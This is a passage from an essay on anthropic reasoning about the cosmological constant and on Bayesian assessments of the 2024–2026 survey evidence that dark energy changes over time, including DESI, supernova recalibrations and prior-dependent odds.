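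Norton questions whether credence should be spread evenly over possibilities because nothing distinguishes them. This counts against a flat prior for the cosmological constant only if ignorance is the sole reason for choosing it. The prior is usually defended on the grounds that the relevant range is narrow and that some models produce a flat distribution. Treating ourselves as a random draw from all observers has no such support from physics, and relies on the step that Norton questions.

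Yann Benétreau-Dupin proposed in 2015 that we represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions, or *imprecise credences*. Bayes' rule updates each distribution separately. The evidence supports a theory if the update raises the theory's probability in every distribution, but not if it raises it in some and lowers it in others. This avoids drawing a sharp conclusion from ignorance, but it can also prevent any conclusion at all. If someone's credences in the multiverse cover the whole range between 0 and 1, they will still cover that range after any amount of evidence. To learn anything, she has to exclude some distributions and justify excluding them.

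Azhar and colleagues reply that "we do not know" is always a possible answer but rarely the most useful one. A person in the path of a tornado has to estimate where it will go. This is a good argument for making an estimate when we have to act, but it is less persuasive about the cosmological constant, where we can wait.

### Sleeping Beauty

The dispute also has a mathematical form, the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes a sleeper once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory of the first waking. *Halfers* say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the coin is fair and she knew she would wake. *Thirders* say it should be 1/3, because only a third of the wakings in a long series of such experiments follow heads.

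Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, a paper first posted in 2024, examines four principles that all look reasonable:

- An event with no chance of happening gets no credence.
- Someone who knows exactly which locations have an observer in them, but not which one is hers, should give each the same credence.
- An observer inside the experiment and one outside it should agree once they have shared everything they know.
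- The inside observer's credences should match the objective chances, given that someone exists to have them.

Barlow proves that the four principles can't all hold unless the number of observers is fixed in advance. Thirders give up the last principle and halfers give up the third, and both choices have strange consequences. Halfers who learn that it is Monday should think that a fair coin still waiting to be tossed will probably land heads. Thirders, by a plausible extension of their reasoning, should be certain without looking that the universe is infinite, because an infinite universe has more observers. Philosophers call this the *presumptuous philosopher* problem.

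Barlow finds that the two approaches give nearly the same answers in a system with many observers and many independent parts, as in typical multiverse models. They agree because the number of observers in such a system hardly varies. This should reassure physicists who calculate what observers in a given multiverse will see. It doesn't help them compare a multiverse with a single universe, because those hypotheses differ enormously in the number of observers.

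Azhar and colleagues try to avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem by weighting possible universes by their number of observers within a theory but not between theories. Suppose that one theory gives equal chances to a universe with a single observer like us and a universe with 1,000. Under this rule, we should be 99.9 per cent sure that we live in the larger one. But if two theories, each with a credence of 50 per cent, predict one of these universes each, we should stay at 50 per cent. The distinction looks arbitrary, because the people in these universes would notice no difference between the two cases.

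*Against Self-Location* (2024) explains why everyday examples may not settle such cases. Someone who wakes up not knowing the time is uncertain about how the world is, rather than about her own location in it, because she wakes at only one time in each way the world might be. Ordinary evidence, such as past mornings, can therefore guide her. An observer in a multiverse, however, may know everything about the world and still not know which of many identical observers she is. Experience with clocks, and with the measurement errors that Garriga and Vilenkin cite in support of typicality, therefore supports the idea that we are randomly drawn observers less strongly than it appears to.

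Dàvila argues that Weinberg's result depends on this choice, which physics does not make for us. If $N$ is the number of observers in a universe, Weinberg in effect used the first of these two rules, and Dàvila considers the second equally coherent:

$$P(\Lambda \mid \text{we observe}) \propto P(\Lambda)\,N(\Lambda) \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\Lambda)\,P(N \ge 1)$$

In the second, every universe with at least one observer counts equally, however many it has. If life is common, every value of the constant up to the 1987 limit has almost the same weight, and the chance of a value as small as ours drops to about 0.4 per cent.

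If life is rare enough, however, the two rules give nearly the same result. Dàvila mentions an estimate in which all the stars in our universe might produce life about once. In a universe with a tenth as many stars, both the expected number of origins of life and the chance of at least one would be much lower. When life is rarer still, the two figures are practically equal, and both are proportional to the number of stars. Dàvila suggests that rare life would make the number of observers fall faster than the number of galaxies, but halving the number of stars only halves the expected number of observers. Weinberg's weighting is therefore more open to dispute if life is common than if it is rare.

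### The ratio between a multiverse and an exact zero

The illustrative figures used for the 1998 discovery show how all this affects the odds between explanations (4) and (1). An exact zero gets a likelihood of 0.01, the chance that astronomers were misled. With the random draw of Martel and colleagues, a multiverse gets 4.5 to 12 per cent, which is half of 9 to 24 per cent. The table also halves the likelihoods under the other multiverse rules, except where a rule requires only that someone has our data.

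| How we reason about our place | Likelihood under a multiverse | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, weighted by matter in galaxies | 0.045 to 0.12 | 5 to 12, for the multiverse |
| Every universe with observers counts equally, and life is common | 0.004 | 3, for exact zero |
| Random draw, weighted by possible observations | 0.00007 | 140, for exact zero |
| This universe, fixed in advance | $5 \times 10^{-58}$ | $2 \times 10^{55}$, for exact zero |
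| Someone somewhere has our data | 1 | between 1 and 100, for the multiverse |

The figure for observations comes from Starkman and Trotta's formula for a constant at least a tenth as large as ours. These ratios account for the constant being both small and nonzero, so they apply to the credences of someone who has not yet taken either fact into account.

Smolin's objection to the 1987 limit changes none of these ratios, because an exact zero also allows galaxies. The enormous figure in the fourth row depends on the large contributions to the vacuum energy being real. A physicist who is 99 per cent sure that they are, and who gives a small constant a 10 per cent chance if they are not, would favour exact zero by about 20 to 1. The range in the last row depends on the size of the universe. If space is infinite and the constant is zero, some astronomers would still measure a positive one by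 chance, so the ratio falls to 1. Thirders would multiply the first ratio by the number of observers in the multiverse for each observer in the single universe. If that number is a million, they get between 5 million and 12 million to 1.

Someone who follows Norton and refuses to choose between the first three rows has a likelihood ratio anywhere between 140 to 1 against the multiverse and 12 to 1 in its favour. If these are the only two explanations and she starts with a credence of 5 per cent in the multiverse, her updated credence could be anywhere between 0.04 and 39 per cent.

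The random draw weighted by galaxies seems the most defensible of these positions, though the choice of what to count remains open. The disagreement matters less as the measurements improve. If the chance that astronomers were misled is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, every ratio based on a random draw favours the multiverse over a constant of exactly zero, even when physicists count observations. This assumes that the cosmological constant causes the expansion to accelerate.

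## 2024 to 2026: evidence that dark energy may change over time

Since 2024, large surveys have found signs that dark energy changes over time, which a cosmological constant would not do. The combined data now depart from a constant by about 3 sigma, or three standard errors. Bayesian comparisons of the same data mostly find much weaker evidence, with odds not far from even. Whether dark energy changes matters for all four explanations of the constant, because if it does, the accelerating expansion of the universe no longer shows that the vacuum energy differs from zero.

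### Two numbers for a changing dark energy

Physicists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, $w = P/\rho$. Vacuum energy has $w = -1$, which keeps its density the same as space expands. If $w$ is above −1 the density falls as space expands, and if $w$ is below −1 the density rises. The usual way to let $w$ change is a straight line:

$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the size of cosmic distances relative to today, $w_0$ is the present value of $w$, and $w_a$ sets how much $w$ differed in the past. A cosmological constant has $w_0 = -1$ and $w_a = 0$. The density then follows from

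$$\frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(\text{today})} = a^{-3(1+w_0+w_a)}\, e^{-3w_a(1-a)}$$

No theory of dark energy predicts this straight line. Physicists use it because it approximates many different theories over the period that supernovae cover.

*Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the tightest measurements so far, with $w_0 = -0.86$ and $w_a = -0.60$ and uncertainties of about 0.04 and 0.18. The table shows what those values imply.

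| Redshift | Size of cosmic distances (today = 1) | $w$ | Density of dark energy (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.31 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.16 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | −1.00 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.86 | 1 |

The density of dark energy has stayed within about 6 per cent of today's value since cosmic distances were half their present size. Dark energy of this kind still accelerates the expansion, but about a quarter less strongly today than a cosmological constant would.

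### From 2.5 sigma to 4.2 and back to about 3

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe made pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be about 480 million light years apart, in today's distances, than a little nearer or farther. Astronomers use this preferred separation, known as *baryon acoustic oscillations*, as a ruler. Its apparent size at different redshifts shows how the universe has expanded.

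DESI's strongest results combine this ruler with the microwave background and one of three large collections of supernovae: Pantheon+, Union3 and the five-year sample from the Dark Energy Survey, a project separate from DESI. The strength of the evidence depends on which collection is used.

| Reported | Data added to the microwave background | Departure from a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DESI's first release and Pantheon+, Union3 or the Dark Energy Survey | 2.5, 3.5 or 3.9 sigma |
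| 2025 | DESI's second release alone | 3.1 sigma |
| 2025 | DESI's second release and the same three collections | 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma |
| November 2025 | DESI's second release and revised Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.2 sigma |
| January 2026 | DESI's second release and revised Pantheon+ or Union3 | 3.2 or 3.4 sigma |
| Mid-2026 | DESI's second release and all the Dark Energy Survey's methods | 3.0 sigma |
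| September 2026 | DESI's second release and 2,884 supernovae from a merged collection | 3.3 sigma |

If dark energy is constant, random errors should produce a 3 sigma departure about once in 370 tries and a 4.2 sigma one about once in 37,000, so the drop from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma was large. It came from a reanalysis by Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, that recalibrated the brightness measurements and replaced an approximate formula for dust in the supernovae's galaxies with the exact one. The supernovae's own constraints on changing dark energy shifted by less than 0.2 sigma, but a small shift can matter much more when the supernova data are combined with other data.

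In 1998, distant supernovae appeared about 0.25 magnitudes fainter than expected without a cosmological constant. But the case that dark energy changes over time, George Efstathiou pointed out in 2024, depends on comparing near and distant supernovae to within 0.01 magnitudes, or about 1 per cent in brightness. He found a discrepancy of 0.04 magnitudes between two collections that contained some of the same supernovae. The Dark Energy Survey's team attributed the discrepancy to better modelling and to different corrections for supernovae too faint to detect.

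The reanalyses narrowed the range of significance across the three supernova collections from 2.8–4.2 sigma to 3.2–3.4 sigma. This makes it less likely that the signal comes from a peculiarity of one collection. But the results all use DESI's second data release and the microwave background, and the collections share many supernovae. The results are therefore not independent, and their likelihood ratios should not be multiplied together.

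### The Dark Energy Survey's own test

The Dark Energy Survey offers a partly separate check. In January 2026 it published results from all six years of its data, with constraints more than twice as strong as its earlier ones, according to AURA's *Dark Energy Survey scientists release analysis of all six years* (2026). Live Science's *'The dream has come true'* reported that models with constant and changing dark energy fitted the results equally well, and that neither explained how matter clusters.

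Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*. They combined the survey's supernovae and sound-wave ruler measurement with two measures of how matter clumps: the positions of 9 million galaxies and the slight distortion of 140 million galaxy images by the gravity of matter in front of them. The survey's data alone depart from a cosmological constant by 2.2 sigma. Adding DESI data raises this to 2.3 sigma, and adding the microwave background as well raises it to 3.0 sigma.

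The team then left out one type of evidence at a time. The departure ranged from 2.3 sigma without the microwave background to 3.2 sigma without the data on clumping. It was 2.6 sigma without supernovae, so an error in supernova calibration could not explain the whole signal. In every case the best fit had $w_0$ above −1 and $w_a$ below 0.

In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the survey's final results "don't quite fit" the leading theory. The same day, Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) quoted the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. It also mentioned a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. In a flat universe, collapse would require the total energy density to fall to zero, so dark energy would have to become negative. Extending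 a straight line fitted to past data is a poor way to predict whether that will happen.

Other analyses from 2026 point in the same direction but are not conclusive. The sound-wave ruler's length depends on when the first atoms formed, and *Modified recombination or dynamical dark energy (or both)?* (2026) finds that the preference for changing dark energy remains when that history is allowed to vary. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) concludes that the revised supernovae "do not strongly exclude a cosmological constant". More data are coming. Lee (2026), in *The Largest 3D Map of the Universe Is Shaking Cosmology*, shows part of DESI's map from its fifth year, but papers from the autumn of 2026 still relied on the 2025 release.

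### Do supernova ages undermine the acceleration?

In November 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul, led by Young-Wook Lee, argued that the universe's expansion is no longer accelerating. They found that supernovae from younger stars are fainter than those from older stars, even after the usual corrections. Distant supernovae come from younger stars on average, so they would look too faint, which could be mistaken for acceleration.

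Camilleri and colleagues published a rebuttal in June 2026. Standard analyses already correct for the mass of each supernova's galaxy, and heavier galaxies tend to contain older stars, so a further correction for age may partly remove the same effect twice. Using a different model of supernova ages also changed their measure of the acceleration, 0.418 ± 0.021, by only 0.001. However, this tests only one model of the ages and cannot rule out a stronger effect that the model leaves out.

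Their other checks are less reassuring. The relation between a supernova's colour and its brightness seems to change with distance, at about 3 sigma. Allowing for that change shifts the measure of acceleration by 0.016, which is most of its uncertainty. Leaving out the 687 nearest supernovae also changes the best fit noticeably. Neither effect comes close to removing the acceleration, but the evidence that dark energy changes over time is much more fragile.

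Even if Lee's team were right, physicists would still need dark energy. Matter supplies only about 30 per cent of the critical density, and in the team's own fit something else supplies the rest and accelerated the expansion in the past. The team is in effect arguing that dark energy changes faster than the other surveys suggest.

### How 3.3 sigma can mean odds of 1.5 to 1

The sigma value measures how surprising the data would be if dark energy were constant. Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the data if dark energy changes. This probability is a marginal likelihood, averaged over all the values of $w_0$ and $w_a$ that the theory allowed.

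Physicists measure how badly a theory fits the data by a number called $\chi^2$ (chi-squared), and the likelihood is proportional to $e^{-\chi^2/2}$. For the merged collection of September 2026, the best-fitting model of changing dark energy has a $\chi^2$ 13.6 lower than the cosmological constant does, so its likelihood is higher by a factor of $e^{6.8}$, or about 900.

A theory would deserve that whole factor only if it had predicted the best-fitting values in advance. The straight-line formula predicted nothing so definite. Camilleri and colleagues let $w_0$ lie anywhere from −3 to −0.4 and $w_a$ anywhere from −3 to 2, an area of 2.6 × 5 = 13. The values that fit well occupy an area of about 0.02. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly

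$$900 \times \frac{0.02}{13} \approx 1.4$$

Their full calculation gives about 1.5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. A physicist who had given this possibility a 10 per cent chance should raise it to about 15 per cent.

The averaging is fair to a theory that allowed all those values, but nobody has a physical reason for choosing exactly that range. A theory that confined $w_0$ and $w_a$ to a tenth of the area that still included the best fit would have a ratio of about 14, which would raise the same physicist's credence to about 60 per cent.

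### Published odds

*A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (Ong, Yallup and Handley, 2025) made such comparisons for DESI's second release. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (Layton, Hall and Robertson, 2026) repeated them, both with a flat prior over a smaller range and with a very different kind of prior. All the rows below include data from DESI and the microwave background.

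| Supernovae added | Reported sigma | Odds, Ong and colleagues | Odds, Layton and colleagues, flat prior | Odds, Layton and colleagues, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 1.8 to 1 for a constant | about even | 100,000 to 1 for a constant |
| Pantheon+ | 2.8 | 5.5 to 1 for a constant | 2.9 to 1 for a constant | 39,000 to 1 for a constant |
| Union3 | 3.8 | 3.9 to 1 for change | 10 to 1 for change | 43,000 to 1 for a constant |
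| Dark Energy Survey, original | 4.2 | 28 to 1 for change | 38 to 1 for change | 250 to 1 for a constant |
| Dark Energy Survey, revised | 3.2 | 1.3 to 1 for a constant | 1.4 to 1 for change | 9,700 to 1 for a constant |

With flat priors, a result of about 3 sigma can slightly favour either constant or changing dark energy. Using the revised supernovae, Popovic's team got odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy, which they still called a weak preference. They used additional measurements of the microwave background, which may account for part of the difference.

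Ong and colleagues explain why the original Dark Energy Survey supernovae had seemed to be such strong evidence that dark energy changes. If dark energy is constant, those supernovae disagree with DESI by nearly 3 sigma, and the two extra parameters in the changing model remove most of the disagreement. But a calibration error could also make two data sets disagree. The recalibration reduced the conflict to about 2 sigma, and the Bayesian odds no longer favored change. Ong and colleagues conclude that the earlier preference came from the calibration, not a physical signal. That conclusion is fair for the Bayesian odds, but the 2.6 sigma preference for change that remains without any supernovae still needs an explanation.

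The *Jeffreys prior* gives more weight to settings where a small change in $w_0$ or $w_a$ would make a large difference to the data. It is appealing because the result does not depend on which quantities a physicist uses to describe the theory. Here it puts the most weight near $w_0 = 0$ and $w_a = 0$, where dark energy would behave like matter and the expansion would not accelerate. The data decisively rule out such settings, so including them greatly reduces the support the theory gets from the data.

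Odds of 9,700 to 1 for a constant are hard to take seriously as a guide to belief. Hardly anyone comparing constant with changing dark energy today would put most of their credence on values that prevent the expansion from accelerating, because physicists have known since 1998 that it does. Layton and colleagues say they have not ruled out evolution or shown that their prior is the right one, but they do show how much the result depends on the prior. Even with flat priors, narrowing the allowed range changed the marginal likelihood by a factor of up to four, which is more than the difference between the sides in several rows of the table.

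Hidden errors limit the odds too, as they did in 1998. A 20 per cent chance of an error that imitates changing dark energy caps the likelihood ratio at 5 to 1. That is not too cautious, given that one recalibration could move the odds from 28 to 1 for change to slightly against it. Camilleri and colleagues similarly warn that about half of the uncertainty in modern supernova measurements comes from systematic errors, which need not follow the statistical rules used to convert a misfit into a number of sigmas.

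### Leaving room for an unknown model

Comparing a constant with one formula for how dark energy changes assumes that one of them is right, but the true theory might be something else. Camilleri and colleagues also fitted a constant with slightly curved space. This fitted better than flat space by 2.6 sigma, although the marginal likelihoods slightly favoured flat space.

*Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison* (2008) proposed adding an unknown model to the models being compared and calling its posterior probability *doubt*. The unknown model is the catch-all hypothesis, whose likelihood nobody can normally calculate. The 2008 paper proposed estimating that likelihood from simulated data, which takes a great deal of computing. In *Should we doubt the cosmological constant?* (2010), March, Starkman and colleagues suggested calculating an upper limit on it instead.

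They fit a very flexible description of dark energy to the data and then pretend that the unknown theory had predicted the best fit exactly. If the flexible description lowers $\chi^2$ by $\Delta\chi^2$, the likelihood ratio between the unknown theory and the constant is at most

$$B_{\max} = e^{\Delta\chi^2/2}$$

March and colleagues admit that no Bayesian should choose a prior after seeing the data. They do so only to find the most support that any unknown theory of dark energy could gain.

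Their rule is to doubt the constant only if this limit, multiplied by the prior credence in an unknown model, is much greater than 1. They also require the constant's own probability to fall, since doubt can grow just because other known models do badly. In 2010 the limit was about 3. With a prior doubt of 1 per cent, the product was only 0.03, so the constant passed. Doubt rose to nearly 6 per cent and the constant's probability doubled from 25 to just over 50 per cent, both because the other known models became less probable.

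The answer changes with the data of September 2026. With the straight-line formula as the flexible description, the limit is about 500 or 900, depending on which of the paper's two methods we use to choose the best fit. A prior doubt of 1 per cent now gives a product of 5 to 9. In the next table, we divide the other 99 per cent equally between a constant and the straight-line formula, and use the published odds of 1.5 to 1 between them.

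| Likelihood ratio, unknown model to constant | Unknown model | Constant | Straight-line formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 36% | 56% |
| 100 | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| 900 (the limit) | 88% | 5% | 7% |

The last row is an upper limit, which a real theory would reach only by predicting the observed expansion history without any adjustment. The rule therefore implies that there is now room for a better theory, whereas in 2010 there was hardly any. This does not make such a theory probable, and hidden errors reduce every figure that favours the unknown model.

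March and colleagues also set the fine-tuning problem aside, because all the models they compared shared it. They question whether a constant correctly describes the universe's expansion. Even if it does, its size could remain unexplained.

### What confirmed change would do to the four explanations

If better data leave no reasonable doubt that dark energy changes, something other than a constant vacuum energy must cause at least part of the acceleration. Abbott and colleagues describe the usual candidate, a new field that has not yet settled into its state of lowest energy. Such a field could account for dark energy if some principle makes the vacuum energy zero, or much smaller than the present energy density of the universe.

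Explanation (1), a mechanism that makes the vacuum energy exactly zero, would then be a candidate again, because a separate field could cause the acceleration instead.

The imaginary sympathiser who updated on the 1998 discovery shows how large the reversal could be. The discovery cut her credence in an exact zero from 85 to 20 per cent and raised her credence in a multiverse from 5 to 57. If a suitable field is equally probable under explanations (1), (2) and (4), confirmed change does not favour any of them, and all that remains of the old evidence is that the vacuum energy is small. She should return roughly to where she was in 1997. If such fields are more or less probable in a multiverse, the result is different:

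| Probability of a changing field in a multiverse, relative to the other explanations | (1) Exact zero | (2) Small value | (4) Multiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 89% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Equal | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Ten times | 59% | 7% | 34% |

The anthropic argument requires only that dark energy was weak enough for galaxies to form. A constant meets that condition, and nothing about observers requires dark energy to be changing noticeably now. If dark energy is changing, the multiverse explanation therefore needs an added assumption, that our region contains a field that causes the change as well as a small vacuum energy. The change would also support the conjecture that string theory forbids steady positive vacuum energy, which would count against the string landscape.

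A defender of the multiverse could argue for the bottom row. String theory seems to supply many very light fields, such as axions, and the energy of a slowly changing field could vary from region to region. Anthropic selection would then limit the field's energy just as it limits a cosmological constant. This argument is sound, but it explains only why the density is small, not how fast it changes.

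Explanation (3), chance, would gain no support, because the large contributions to the vacuum energy would still have to cancel by accident. Explanation (2) could gain support if its mechanism left a remainder that changes over time, as in Sorkin's everpresent Λ. A mechanism that predicted the measured $w_0$ and $w_a$ would gain far more support than any of the explanations would in its present form.

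In 2000 Weinberg argued that changing fields do not solve the original problem, because the theory of such a field does not determine the zero of energy. Physicists still have to explain why the large quantum contributions leave no constant behind. A return to explanation (1) would revive the hopes of 1997, but the mechanism would still be missing.

The field would also introduce another small quantity, the mass of its particles. For the field to change as slowly as dark energy does, they would have to be more than $10^{38}$ times lighter than an electron. In the best fit, $w$ also crosses −1, which Abbott and colleagues note is impossible for an ordinary single field. A crossing would require something more complicated, such as an interaction between dark energy and dark matter or a change to the theory of gravity. But it might be partly an effect of the straight-line formula, since the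 data constrain $w$ best at redshifts below about 0.5 and the formula extends the slope found there to earlier times.

For now the sympathiser has to average over both possibilities. If she gave changing dark energy a 10 per cent chance before the new surveys and accepts odds of 1.5 to 1, she now gives it 15 per cent. If she uses the middle row of the table for that case, her credence in a multiverse falls from 57 to about 49 per cent. If she instead accepts the 5 to 1 odds from Popovic's team, it falls to about 38 per cent.
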